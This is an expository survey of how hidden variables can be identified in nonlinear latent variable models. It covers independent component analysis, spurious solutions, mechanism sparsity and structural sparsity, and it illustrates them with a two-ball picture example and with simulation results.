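# Recovering Hidden Variables by Assuming Sparse or Independent Mechanisms

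## Why can data alone not reveal the hidden variables behind it?

Latent variable models explain measured data in terms of unmeasured quantities, called latent variables or latents. Work on signal separation calls them sources. For example, a psychologist may explain test scores by a few underlying abilities, and an engineer may explain the recordings from several microphones by the voices in the room. Such a model is most useful when its latents are the ones that really produced the data, because a researcher can then interpret each one and work out what would happen if it changed.

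Very different sets of hidden variables can explain the same data equally well. Researchers address this in two broad ways. They either label the data, for example with the time or environment in which each data point arose, or assume something about the structure of the process. They might assume that few things influence each hidden variable, that each hidden variable affects few of the observations, or that each affects them in its own direction. A small worked example shows why the data alone are not enough.

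### Two balls in a picture

Suppose a camera takes pictures of two balls, one red and one blue, each of which slides along its own horizontal track. A picture has thousands of pixels, but only the position of the red ball, s₁, and the position of the blue ball, s₂, vary from one picture to the next. Each position is a number between 0 (far left) and 1 (far right). The two positions are the latents, s, and the pixel values are the observations, x. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) also uses the position of an object in an image as an example. The rule that turns positions into pixels is the mixing function f, also called the decoder, so x = f(s). The basic theory assumes that f is smooth and that it is invertible, meaning that no two arrangements of the balls give the same picture. It also assumes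 that the latents are independent, so knowing one ball's position doesn't help predict the other's.

The Jacobian of f is a table of its partial derivatives, with a row for each pixel and a column for each latent. Column 1 lists how much each pixel brightens or darkens when the red ball moves slightly to the right. The table can differ from picture to picture, since moving a ball at the left edge changes different pixels than moving a ball in the middle.

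Most theorems assume as many observed variables as latents, whereas a picture has far more pixels than latents. The possible pictures of the two balls still form only a two-dimensional surface inside the space of all pixel values, and Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, explain that the theory carries over to such a surface with minor changes.

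The question is then whether the pictures determine s₁ and s₂. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of data. In their simple example of a model that is not identifiable, a computer draws a number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive and tails otherwise. The frequency of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so even unlimited data would reveal that ratio but not μ. No estimation method could recover μ, because all settings of the model with the same ratio produce the same distribution of heads and tails.

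The strict definition is too strong for latents, because the pictures don't determine which ball is "first" or whether to record a position in centimetres or as the logarithm of centimetres. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) therefore counts two models as equivalent if they differ only in the order of the latents and in an invertible function applied to each latent separately. A model can still fail this looser standard if a recovered latent mixes the two positions. Such a latent is called entangled, and a model that fits the data perfectly with entangled latents is called a spurious solution.

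### The linear case, and the Gaussian exception

Mixing is linear when every observation is a weighted sum of the latents: x = As, where A is a fixed table of weights. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to undo the mixing so that the recovered latents are independent. In the linear case, the data determine the latents up to order and scale if the latents are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian. Pierre Comon published this theorem in 1994, and Buchholz and colleagues prove it again. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, gives a self-contained proof and traces the mathematics back to work from the 1930s to 1950s on what makes the Gaussian distribution special.

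*Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) explains how assuming independence helps recover the latents. A routine first step, whitening, rescales the data and removes all correlation, which determines the mixing matrix A up to an unknown rotation. If two independent latents have uniform distributions, their joint values fill a square, which becomes a diamond when rotated by 45 degrees. The diamond's two coordinates are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because at the far right corner the vertical coordinate can only be zero. Rotating the diamond until the dependence disappears recovers the latents. For other distributions, the same idea leads to searching for the least Gaussian directions, since a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves.

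Two Gaussian latents defeat this search. The joint density of two independent standard Gaussians is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the centre. The cloud of points is round, and a turned round cloud looks exactly like the original. Turn it by 45 degrees, and the new coordinates are

y₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and y₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

The covariance of y₁ and y₂ is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. So y₁ and y₂ are also two independent standard Gaussians, and they fit the data as well as the true sources do. But each has a correlation of only 1/√2, or about 0.71, in absolute value with either true source. If only one latent is Gaussian, ICA can still recover it, because there is no other Gaussian latent to mix it with. If several are Gaussian, ICA recovers the non-Gaussian latents but leaves the Gaussian ones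 mixed with each other.

The 0.71 is also the rotated Gaussians' score on the field's usual metric, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Experimenters who simulate their data know the true latents, so they can correlate every recovered latent with every true one, ignore the signs, pair them one to one to make the correlations as high as possible, and average over the pairs. A perfect recovery scores 1. Because the rotated Gaussians score 0.71 even though each recovered latent is an equal mixture of both true ones, an MCC of 0.7 does not show that a method has mostly separated the latents. Papers also calculate the MCC in different ways. According to *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026), several recent implementations report a squared variant, on which the same rotation would score about 0.5. Some papers use Pearson correlation, which measures how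 closely two variables follow a straight line, while others use Spearman correlation, which compares ranks and so is unaffected when a latent's scale is unevenly stretched or compressed.

High scores can also be misleading. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, built artificial encoders with known faults and found that MCC can reach 0.97 for entangled latents if the true latents are strongly correlated. For example, suppose there are two true latents with equal variance, and each recovered latent is one of them plus half of the other. If the true latents are independent, the MCC is 0.89. If they have a correlation of 0.9, the same mixing gives an MCC of 0.99, because each true latent is now close to the other. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) contains a similar warning about latents that cause one another. Joshi and colleagues also found that the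 score rises when a method returns many latents relative to the sample size, even if those latents are pure noise.

### Two ways to build a spurious solution

Pictures are not weighted sums of positions, so the mixing function must be nonlinear. Searching for non-Gaussian directions then no longer works, because a nonlinear function can give any single variable any distribution. Mathematicians have two standard ways of using this freedom to construct incorrect solutions.

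The French statistician Georges Darmois published the older one in the early 1950s. Take any two measurements that together fix the positions of both balls, say their average x₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/2 and the gap x₂ = s₁ − s₂. Replace the average by its rank, that is, by the share of all pictures whose average is no larger. Then replace the gap by its rank among only those pictures that have the same average:

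y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

Suppose both balls are equally likely to be anywhere on their tracks, and one picture has red at 0.5 and blue at 0.3. Their average is 0.4, and the gap, red minus blue, is 0.2. Of all pictures, 32% have an average of 0.4 or less. Among those with an average of exactly 0.4, the gap is spread evenly from −0.8 to 0.8, so 62.5% have a gap of 0.2 or less. The new latents are these two ranks, 0.32 and 0.625. Whatever the first rank is, the second is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The new latents are therefore independent and uniform, as the true positions are, but neither is the position of a ball.

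The procedure could have started from any other measurement instead of the average, including a single raw observation. Independence alone therefore cannot rule out any observed variable as one of the hidden ones, a consequence that Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) call absurd in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*. With more than two variables, the procedure continues in the same way, ranking each new variable among the cases that agree on all the earlier ones. Gresele and colleagues add that it produces independent components even from data whose true latents were dependent. Someone who looks for independent latents in smooth, unlabelled data can therefore always find some, so finding them is no evidence that independent latents produced the data.

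The second recipe starts from the true latents and scrambles them. It exploits the Gaussian exception by a detour: convert each latent to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. In the notation of Gresele and colleagues the "rotated-Gaussian" map is

a = F⁻¹ ∘ Φ ∘ R ∘ Φ⁻¹ ∘ F,

which one reads from right to left. F turns each latent into its rank, Φ⁻¹ turns each rank into the standard Gaussian value with that rank, R rotates, and Φ and F⁻¹ undo the first two steps.

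If the balls' positions are uniform between 0 and 1, the rank of a position equals the position, so F leaves positions unchanged. The picture with the red ball at 0.9 and the blue ball at 0.5 has latents (0.9, 0.5). In a standard Gaussian distribution, 90% of values lie below 1.28 and 50% lie below 0, so these latents map to the point (1.28, 0). Rotating this point by 45 degrees gives about (0.91, 0.91). About 82% of Gaussian values lie below 0.91, so the scrambled latents are about (0.82, 0.82).

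If the red ball slides from 0.9 to 0.5 and the blue one stays where it is, the scrambled latents go from (0.82, 0.82) to (0.5, 0.5). Both change although only one ball moved, and over all pictures each scrambled latent has a correlation of about 0.69, in absolute value, with the position of each ball. Still, the scrambled latents are independent and uniform. Their decoder undoes the scrambling and then draws the picture as before, so it reproduces every picture with exactly the right frequency. Rotations by any angle fit the pictures equally well, but only quarter turns avoid mixing the two positions, because they merely swap the balls or reverse a direction.

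### What the impossibility results exclude

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing limits the mixing function, and described how to construct whole families of them. The same paper gives a first exception. For two latents and a mixing function that preserves angles, the solution is unique up to a rotation, given some further assumptions. The non-uniqueness result applies when the mixing function is unrestricted and the data have no order, meaning that each observation is drawn independently from the same distribution.

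Nearly twenty years later, Locatello and colleagues applied the point to a part of machine learning that had largely overlooked it. Researchers there were training variational autoencoders, neural networks that learn an encoder from data to latents and a decoder back to data. They hoped to get disentangled latents, in which a change in one true factor changes only one recovered latent. Locatello and colleagues proved that for any two or more independent latents with a density, infinitely many invertible maps leave the joint distribution unchanged but make every new latent depend on every old one almost everywhere. A method given only the data therefore cannot tell the original latents from the scrambled ones, and the latents it recovers cannot be disentangled with respect to both.

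This result rules out any guarantee that would hold for every generative model with independent latents and rely on unlabelled observations alone. Neither infinite data nor a more realistic assumption about the distribution of the latents, such as letting them be correlated, would restore it. Locatello and colleagues proved their theorem for independent latents and expected it to extend to other distributions. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) proves that such a model is unidentifiable under any distribution over the latents that does not vary with some further observed quantity.

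The theorem still allows success on data with the right structure. Locatello and colleagues write that real generative processes may have structure that a method could exploit, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) likewise says that some models may naturally favor the true latents over the scrambled ones. To test whether the methods of the time did so, the team trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, seven data sets, six settings of each method's main parameter and 50 random starting points. The starting point and the parameter setting seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to pick out the good models without the true labels. This is strong evidence against those six methods on those data sets, most of which were simple computer-made images, but it has little bearing on methods that build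 in some other assumption.

### What labels can do

Auxiliary variables were the first remedy with general proofs. An auxiliary variable, u, is an extra observed quantity that changes the distribution of the latents. It may be a time index, a class label, the recent history of a signal, or a video's soundtrack. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner assume that the latents are independent once u is known, and add no restrictions on the mixing function.

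In the two-ball example, suppose that in some sessions somebody holds the blue ball close to 0.5 while the red ball still moves freely. The true positions remain independent within those sessions, but the scrambled latents do not. When the blue ball is at 0.5, its Gaussian value is 0, so the rotation gives both scrambled latents the same value. A scrambling that fits one distribution of the latents can therefore be detected under another, and each new session provides another test for ruling out spurious solutions.

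For n latents, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner require 2n + 1 values of u, or five for the two balls and 21 for ten latents. These values must also satisfy a condition on the latents' log-densities. At any point, each latent's log-density has a slope and a curvature, so each value of u gives a list of 2n numbers. When the list for one reference value is subtracted from the lists for the other 2n values, none of the resulting lists may be a weighted sum of the others. If u does not affect a latent's distribution, that latent's entries in the subtracted lists are all zero, and the condition fails however many values of u there are. When the condition holds, the latents are identifiable up to order and a separate invertible function for each. The method trains a neural network to distinguish true pairs of x and u from pairs with shuffled values of u, and the network's last hidden layer ends up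 containing the latents.

The paper acknowledges that this condition, the Assumption of Variability, is its only assumption that is neither weak nor natural. It rules out some of the most familiar cases, including Gaussian latents for which u changes only the mean and variance. In such simple cases, the latents can remain linearly mixed, and separating them requires a further step, such as linear ICA. The proof also concerns the limit of infinite data. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), neither this result nor its counterpart for variational autoencoders establishes how large a sample a practitioner needs.

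Labels that vary this richly are often hard to get. The scrambled solution also looks contrived because each of its latents moves both balls at once, whereas in the world each ball has its own position. Three families of assumptions are attempts to make this objection precise. Mechanism sparsity is the assumption that each latent depends on few past latents or few auxiliary variables, as when one button on a control panel pushes only the red ball. Structural sparsity restricts which latents affect which observations tightly enough to single out each latent, as when some pixels respond only to the red ball. Gresele and colleagues proposed independent mechanism analysis (IMA), which assumes that the columns of the Jacobian are orthogonal at every point, so that each latent changes the picture in a direction at right angles to all the others.

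## How do sparse influences from actions and the past identify hidden variables?

Suppose somebody moves the two balls with a control panel, and one dial pushes only the red ball. Each scrambled latent mixes both positions, so turning that dial changes both latents. A diagram of the scrambled model therefore needs more arrows from dials to latents than a diagram of the true model. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López et al., 2021) uses this difference by choosing, among the models that fit the data perfectly, one with as few arrows as possible. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López et al., 2026) extends the theory to a much wider class of distributions and to processes in which only some of the latents can be recovered.

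The learner must still observe actions, know which experiment produced each data point, or have the data in time order. Sparsity only loosens the requirements on this extra information. For ten latents, the theorem of Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner needs 21 settings of the auxiliary variable. With sparsity, one baseline and ten interventions are enough if each intervention shifts the mean or variance of a different latent.

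### The model and its two graphs

At each time step the observation is x = f(s) plus Gaussian noise, where f is a smooth, invertible mixing function as before. Each latent has a mechanism, which is the distribution of its present value given past latents and past actions. Two graphs show which actions and past latents each mechanism depends on. The action graph has an arrow from an action to a latent if the action affects it. The time graph has an arrow from one latent to another, or from a latent to itself, if past values of the first affect the present value of the second. Mechanisms are sparse when these graphs have few arrows. The learner has to estimate both graphs along with the latents.

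Lachapelle and colleagues illustrate this with a scene containing a tree, a robot and a ball. A remote control turns the robot's wheels, so the action graph has a single arrow, which points to the robot's position. Nothing moves the tree, but it affects the robot and the ball because both can bump into it. The robot affects the ball by running into it. Each object's position also depends on its own previous position.

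The model assumes that the present latents are independent of each other given the past and the actions, which rules out effects between latents at the same instant. Lachapelle and colleagues defend this by arguing that causes take time to act, so a fast enough camera will capture the cause before the effect. They concede that a slow camera creates dependence within a single picture, and that the model is wrong if this dependence is strong. Invertibility, the assumption that a picture determines the latents, is also restrictive. If the ball can hide behind either the tree or the robot, a picture doesn't show where it is, and the theorems no longer apply.

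### How mixing adds arrows

The proofs compare a learned model with the true one through the entanglement map, v, which takes the learned latents of a picture and returns its true latents. Nobody can compute v in practice without the true latents, but it exists whenever both models fit the data perfectly. The entanglement graph records which learned latents each true latent depends on. Recovery is complete when every true latent depends on exactly one learned latent and no two true latents depend on the same one.

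Both models give the data the same distribution, so the usual rule for changing variables connects their densities. Write u for the actions, p for the true density of the latents and p̂ for the learned one, and leave out the past for brevity:

log p̂(s | u) = log p(v(s) | u) + log |det Dv(s)|.

Dv is the Jacobian of v. Now differentiate both sides, first with respect to the latents and then with respect to the actions. The last term doesn't contain u, so it vanishes at the second step, which leaves

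Ĥ = (Dv)ᵀ H.

H is the true model's matrix of second derivatives, with a row for each latent and a column for each action, and Ĥ is the same matrix for the learned model. The superscript T swaps the rows and columns of Dv.

The zeros of H follow from the assumption that latents don't affect each other instantaneously. Because the present latents are independent given the past and the actions, the log density is a sum with one term per latent, and each term contains only the actions that affect that latent. The entry of H for a latent and an action is therefore zero whenever the action graph has no arrow between them. (If the red ball affected the blue one at the same instant, the red position would also appear in the blue ball's term, and the argument would fail.) By the same argument, an entry of Ĥ is zero whenever the learned graph has no corresponding arrow. Requiring the learned graph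 to have few arrows thus forces most entries of Ĥ to be zero, but a Jacobian that mixes many latents would usually make those entries nonzero.

A small case shows the count. Let each ball have its own dial, and let its position be the dial's setting plus Gaussian noise with variance 1, on tracks so long that their ends don't matter:

s₁ = u₁ + e₁ and s₂ = u₂ + e₂.

The log density is −½(s₁ − u₁)² − ½(s₂ − u₂)² plus a constant. Its second derivative with respect to s₁ and u₁ is 1, and with respect to s₁ and u₂ it is 0. So H has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the true action graph has two arrows.

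Suppose the latents are rotated by 45 degrees, as in the Gaussian example of the previous section. The noise cloud is round, so the rotated latents y₁ and y₂ are still independent given the dials, and the rotated model fits the data perfectly. But their means are now (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and (u₁ + u₂)/√2. Every entry of Ĥ is 0.71 or −0.71, so the rotated model has four arrows instead of two, and a learner that minimises the number of arrows rejects it. Only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees keep the count at two, and these just swap the balls or reverse a direction.

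The auxiliary-variable theory does not cover this example, because the dials change only the means of the latents. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* lists Gaussian latents of constant variance as a counterexample to its theorem. They also find a changing variance implausible in settings like the robot scene, where motion is nearly deterministic.

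### When the sparsest model is wrong

If a single dial replaces the two and pushes both balls equally far, then s₁ = u + e₁ and s₂ = u + e₂, and the true action graph has two arrows. In the turned model, y₁ is proportional to the gap between the balls, which the dial doesn't affect, and y₂ has mean √2u, so there is only one arrow. The turned model fits the data as well as the true model, so a learner that minimises arrows will choose it and get two entangled latents.

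The theorems exclude this case with an assumption called sufficient influence. It concerns the column of H that belongs to one action, which can change with the past latents and the settings of the actions. If the action affects k latents, then at almost every value of the present latents, there must be k combinations of past latents and action settings whose columns are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The shared dial affects two latents, but its column is always (1, 1), so the assumption is false and the theorem gives no guarantee.

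The same thing happens when the pushes are unequal. If the dial pushes the blue ball three times as far as the red one, the column is always (1, 3), and turning the latents until one axis lies along that direction again leaves a single arrow. Lachapelle and colleagues note that the assumption fails in every Gaussian model of this kind whose means are linear in the actions, unless each action affects at most one latent.

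Nonlinear effects can satisfy this condition. If the dial pushes the red ball by u and the blue ball by u², the column is (1, 2u), which is (1, 0) when u = 0 and (1, 2) when u = 1. These two vectors are linearly independent. No rotation of the latents can now remove an arrow, because no weighted sum of u and u² stays constant as u changes. *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) compares this kind of condition to faithfulness, the assumption in causal discovery that variables are never independent by coincidence. Both rule out effects that happen to cancel, but a fixed ratio between two effects can arise without a coincidence, since any action that moves a rigid group of objects produces such a ratio.

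With sufficient influence in place, the loose argument about filling in zeros becomes a proof:

1. Since v is invertible, one can number the learned latents so that every diagonal entry of Dv is nonzero.
2. Pick an action and one latent i that it affects. Because the action's columns span every direction among its targets, some weighted sum of them is 1 at latent i and 0 elsewhere.
3. Multiplying that sum by (Dv)ᵀ gives row i of Dv, and the equation for Ĥ says the result can be nonzero only at latents that the action affects in the learned model.
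4. The diagonal entry of that row is nonzero, so the action affects learned latent i too. Every true arrow therefore appears in the learned graph.
5. If the learned graph has no more arrows than the true one, the two graphs are identical. Row i of Dv must then be zero at every latent that the action doesn't affect.

Finally, continuity implies that the same numbering works for all values of the latents. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien conclude that true latent i does not depend on learned latent j if some action targets i but not j.

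### What the past can replace

Past latents can take the place of actions. Differentiating with respect to a past latent instead of an action gives a matrix H with a row for each present latent and a column for each past one, and the equation becomes

Ĥ = (Dv)ᵀ H Dv,

with the first Jacobian evaluated at the present latents and the second at the past ones. A learner who minimises arrows in the time graph again pushes Dv towards sparsity, subject to a corresponding assumption of sufficient influence. The matrices H that occur under different circumstances must now span as many dimensions as the time graph has arrows.

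Linear dynamics break that assumption. Lachapelle and colleagues give a family of linear Gaussian models in which every latent may depend on the past of every other, with symmetric weights, while an action pushes only the first. For two latents one could choose these weights:

s₁ = 0.5 s₁′ + 0.3 s₂′ + u + e₁ and s₂ = 0.3 s₁′ + 0.5 s₂′ + e₂,

where a prime marks the previous time step and e₁ and e₂ are independent with equal variance. The true model has four arrows in the time graph and one in the action graph, five in all. The same 45-degree turn gives

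y₁ = 0.2 y₁′ + u/√2 + noise and y₂ = 0.8 y₂′ + u/√2 + noise.

Each rotated latent depends only on its own past, which leaves two arrows in time, but the action now needs an arrow to each latent. The entangled model therefore has four arrows, one fewer than the true model's five, and it fits the data equally well. Here H is the same at every moment, so it spans only one of the four dimensions required by the assumption.

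The action in this example does satisfy its own condition, because it affects only one latent. The true model has one action arrow and the alternative has two, so minimising action arrows alone selects the true model, and the theorem for actions guarantees that the first latent comes out unmixed. A learner who minimises the total number of arrows across both graphs loses that guarantee. The learner should therefore not accept extra arrows in one graph to remove arrows from the other, although the optimisation problem that Lachapelle and colleagues write down puts a single limit on both. They avoid this problem in their experiments by learning only one graph at a time.

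Without actions, sparse influences from the past identify the latents only under further conditions. The general proof compares matrices H at points where the past and present latents have the same value. If the present depends only on the previous step, fixing those values also fixes H, so the present must depend on at least two previous steps. A narrower theorem avoids this requirement. If the noise is, for instance, Gaussian with constant variance, and the latents' expected values vary enough, the entanglement map must be linear. Its Jacobian is then the same everywhere, so the proof can compare H at points with different latent values, and dependence on one previous step suffices if the dynamics are sufficiently nonlinear.

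Time series can also identify latents without sparse dynamics. *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies latents that evolve continuously under random disturbances, in two environments with the same laws of motion but different amounts of noise. It proves that the latents are identifiable, however dense the laws of motion, if the noise in each latent is independent of the rest and the ratio of its variances in the two environments differs from latent to latent. Suppose two latents both have noise variance 1 in the first environment, but variances 1 and 4 in the second. After the 45-degree turn, the noises are still uncorrelated in the first environment but have a correlation of −0.6 in the second, which rules out the turn. If both variances had risen to 4, the turned noises would be uncorrelated in both environments, and the turn could not be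 ruled out. Someone who has two suitable environments therefore doesn't need to assume sparse dynamics, but does need to trust that the noise is independent across latents.

### Full and partial recovery

Even when both graphs are correct, they may not separate every latent. In the earlier example, the dial pushes red by u and blue by u². Sufficient influence holds, but the true and turned models both have two arrows, so nothing rules out the turned model.

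Lachapelle and colleagues gave a graphical criterion for full recovery. Take any latent i and any other latent j. At least one of the following must hold:

- some action affects i but not j;
- some past latent affects i but not j;
- i affects the future of some latent that j does not affect.

For each latent i, the criterion considers three sets: the latents affected by every action that affects i, the latents affected by every past latent that affects i, and the latents that affect everything i affects. It holds if, for every i, only i is in all three sets. A simple sufficient condition is that each latent depends on its own past and no two latents affect each other. The scene with the tree, robot and ball meets this condition. The graph can still have many arrows, because up to half of all possible arrows between different latents can be present without any pair running both ways.

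Actions can also separate latents when every action affects more than one. Suppose there are three latents, and the first action affects latents 1 and 2, the second affects 1 and 3, and the third affects 2 and 3. For any two latents, some action affects the first but not the second, so all three are identifiable, provided the actions have sufficient influence.

When the criterion fails, the 2026 theory predicts which latents stay mixed. If the only information is the remote control's effect on the robot, one learned latent will be the robot's position, possibly on a stretched scale. The others may be arbitrary mixtures involving the tree, the ball and the robot. If the learner uses only the time graph and the robot has been programmed to follow the ball, the robot and the ball affect each other and stay mixed, but the tree is separated from both. Combining the two graphs works better than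 using either alone. One learned latent then contains only the robot's position, although the latent for the ball may still contain some of it too.

Such partial results are often what one wants. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien give the example of an object's position, whose coordinate axes are usually arbitrary. A method typically cannot tell which axes the true model used, but it can separate that object's coordinates from those of other objects.

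### Interventions whose targets nobody knows

An action in this theory can be a label for the experiment that produced a data point. The learner has to know which intervention took place, but not which latents it changed. The arrows from that label in the action graph point to the intervention's targets, and the method estimates these arrows along with the rest of the model. The intervention may fix a latent's mechanism completely or only alter it slightly.

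Interventions that target several latents at once are harder to use. A single intervention is either on or off, so in data without time order it gives only one comparison with the baseline, and one comparison cannot span the directions of two targets. Lachapelle and colleagues describe two solutions. In a time series, the effect of the same intervention can depend on the state of the system, which gives more comparisons. Without a time series, the experimenter needs groups of interventions known to target the same latents, but doesn't need to know which latents those are. Lachapelle and colleagues believe theirs was the first guarantee for interventions on several latents under nonlinear mixing.

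The drawback is that latents in data without time order must be independent of each other within each experiment. Several groups showed in 2023 that interventions can identify latents that cause one another at the same instant, but their results cover only interventions on one latent at a time. For time series, Lippe and colleagues (2023) also allowed instantaneous effects but required known intervention targets.

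In 2021, Schölkopf and colleagues proposed the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that when circumstances change, only a few of a system's mechanisms change at a time. The theory here formalizes this as sparsity of the action graph. By its theorems, sparse shifts identify latents only if the shifts differ in their targets and have sufficient influence. If every change affected the same two mechanisms, for example, the hypothesis would hold, but the two corresponding latents would remain mixed.

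In a related approach, the learner has pairs of observations from before and after a change. *Weakly supervised representation learning with sparse perturbations* (Ahuja et al., 2022) assumes that each change alters only a few latents. The scrambled latents break this assumption, because both change when only the red ball slides. An earlier result by Locatello and colleagues (2020) has a condition that resembles the graphical criterion. For each latent, two independently chosen changes must have a positive probability of sharing that latent and no other.

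Sparse perturbations require most latents to keep exactly the same value within a pair, whereas mechanism sparsity allows every latent to change at every step, as objects in a busy video would. It requires only that there be few arrows between latents.

### Tests on simulated data

To apply the theory, Lachapelle and colleagues train a variational autoencoder in which every possible arrow has a switch with a learned probability of being on. They limit the expected number of switches that are on. The limit initially allows all arrows, and they lower it gradually over the first half of training to avoid settling on a sparse graph too early.

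The final limit is hard to choose because the true number of arrows is unknown in real applications. Fit can't guide the choice, since it often gets worse as the latents become less entangled. Lachapelle and colleagues instead train several networks from different random starting points for each limit and prefer the limit at which the networks' results agree most. They also had to exclude graphs with fewer arrows than latents, because the results for one data set agreed on graphs that were far too sparse. The procedure chose a reasonable limit in most cases, though not always the best one.

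Each simulated data set has ten latents, 20 observed variables and a million examples, and the mixing function is a random neural network. Half of the data sets have actions and no dependence on the past, and half have the reverse. The competing methods include iVAE, the auxiliary-variable autoencoder from *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*; TCVAE, which penalises dependence between latents and ignores actions and time; and two methods that use time order, PCL and SlowVAE.

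When each latent responded to two actions and all the assumptions held, the sparse method's MCC was close to 1 and its graph was almost exactly right. In a variant where the actions also changed the variance of the latents, its MCC was 0.98. The same network scored 0.70 without the limit on arrows, while iVAE scored 0.59, TCVAE 0.55 and an untrained encoder 0.37. The other methods kept the information about the true latents but mixed them together. Weighted sums of iVAE's latents could predict the true ones with an average correlation of 0.94.

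When Lachapelle and colleagues broke sufficient influence by making the effects of the actions linear, the MCC fell to 0.86. The theory predicts a fall, but this was still well above the 0.62 of the network without a limit on arrows. A plausible reason it stayed higher is that each latent shared its two actions with different neighbours, so a turn that removed an arrow from one action would add arrows to others. With linear dynamics in time, the limit on arrows brought no improvement, and SlowVAE did better, with an MCC of 0.71, though its settings were chosen using the true latents.

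The most informative test used random action graphs with different shares of the possible arrows. For each share, Lachapelle and colleagues also calculated the average number of arrows in the predicted entanglement graph. This number is 10 if all ten latents are separable and 100 if every latent may mix with every other.

| Possible arrows present | MCC without a limit on arrows | MCC with the limit | Arrows in the predicted entanglement graph |
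|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.69 | 45.0 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.85 | 25.8 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.94 | 15.8 |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.88 | 15.8 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 45.0 |

The sparsest graphs did poorly. With ten actions and a 10% chance of each arrow, about 35% of latents respond to no action, and nothing distinguishes those latents from one another. At 90%, nearly every action affects nearly every latent, so the latents are just as hard to tell apart. Differences between their patterns of arrows identify the latents, and these differences are largest at intermediate densities.

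In the time-series data, each latent always depended on its own past, so none lacked arrows. The score was 1.00 when 10% of the other possible arrows were present, 0.99 at 20%, and 0.82 at 40%. The theory still predicted almost complete recovery at 40%, but the method got about 27% of the possible arrows wrong. For denser graphs, then, the obstacle was finding the right graph, a step the theorems assume succeeds.

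Partial recovery also matched the theory's predictions. In one of Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien's simulations, a graph that fails the criterion gave an MCC of only 0.87. When they predicted each true latent from only the learned latents that the theory allows it to mix with, the average correlation was 1.0, compared with 0.70 without the limit on arrows.

These tests were run under conditions that favored the method. The number of latents was known, the samples were very large, and in the main comparisons the limit on arrows equalled the true number. The list of author contributions mentions experiments on images that are not in the paper.

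Evidence from real data is more indirect. The main application is single-cell biology, where experimenters perturb a gene and measure the effects in individual cells. The perturbation is the action, and the latents it changes are unknown. According to Lachapelle and colleagues, Lopez and colleagues (2023) found that models with sparse mechanisms adapt faster to unseen interventions than entangled models do. Faster adaptation is useful to biologists whether or not the learned latents are real, but it can't confirm that they are, because a cell's true latents aren't known and so can't be compared with the learned ones.

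## How does a sparse map to the observations identify hidden variables?

Without actions or time order, a learner can still look for sparsity in the mixing function. In the two-ball pictures, each ball changes only the pixels along its own track, whereas each scrambled latent changes pixels along both tracks. The scrambled decoder's Jacobian therefore has more nonzero entries than the true decoder's, so a learner that prefers sparse decoders rejects the scrambled one. Psychologists have long used a linear version of this idea, Louis Thurstone's "simple structure", to choose among solutions in factor analysis.

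*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) proves a theorem of this kind for nonlinear mixing without an auxiliary variable. One of the theorem's four assumptions is much stronger than it looks, which limits where the guarantee applies.

### The four assumptions

The theorem concerns n independent latents s and n observations x = f(s). Observation i responds to latent j if the derivative ∂xᵢ/∂sⱼ is nonzero for at least one value of the latents. Let Fᵢ be the set of latents to which observation i responds, and let |F| be the total number of nonzero entries in the Jacobian J, counted in this way. A hat marks the same quantities in the learned model. Zheng and colleagues assume the following:

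1. The mixing function f is invertible, and both f and its inverse are smooth.
2. For each observation i, there are |Fᵢ| values of the latents at which the i-th rows of J are linearly independent. There is also a constant matrix T, with nonzero entries in the same places as ∂s/∂ŝ, such that the i-th row of J·T is zero outside F̂ᵢ at each of those values.
3. The learned model has no more nonzero entries than the true one: |F̂| ≤ |F|.
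4. For each latent k, there is a set Cₖ of observations that have only that latent in common: ⋂ Fᵢ = {k}, where i runs over Cₖ.

Each learned latent is then an invertible function of a single true latent. The first half of the second assumption resembles sufficient influence from the previous section. It fails, for example, if an observation is s₁ + s₂, because that observation's row is then (1, 1) everywhere. The third assumption is that the learner chooses the sparsest model that fits, and the fourth is structural sparsity.

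A latent's footprint is the set of observations that respond to it. Structural sparsity, the fourth assumption, holds exactly when no footprint lies inside another. If latent 1's footprint lies inside latent 2's, every observation that responds to latent 1 also responds to latent 2, so no set of observations can single out latent 1. If no footprint lies inside another, each latent has a set of observations that singles it out.

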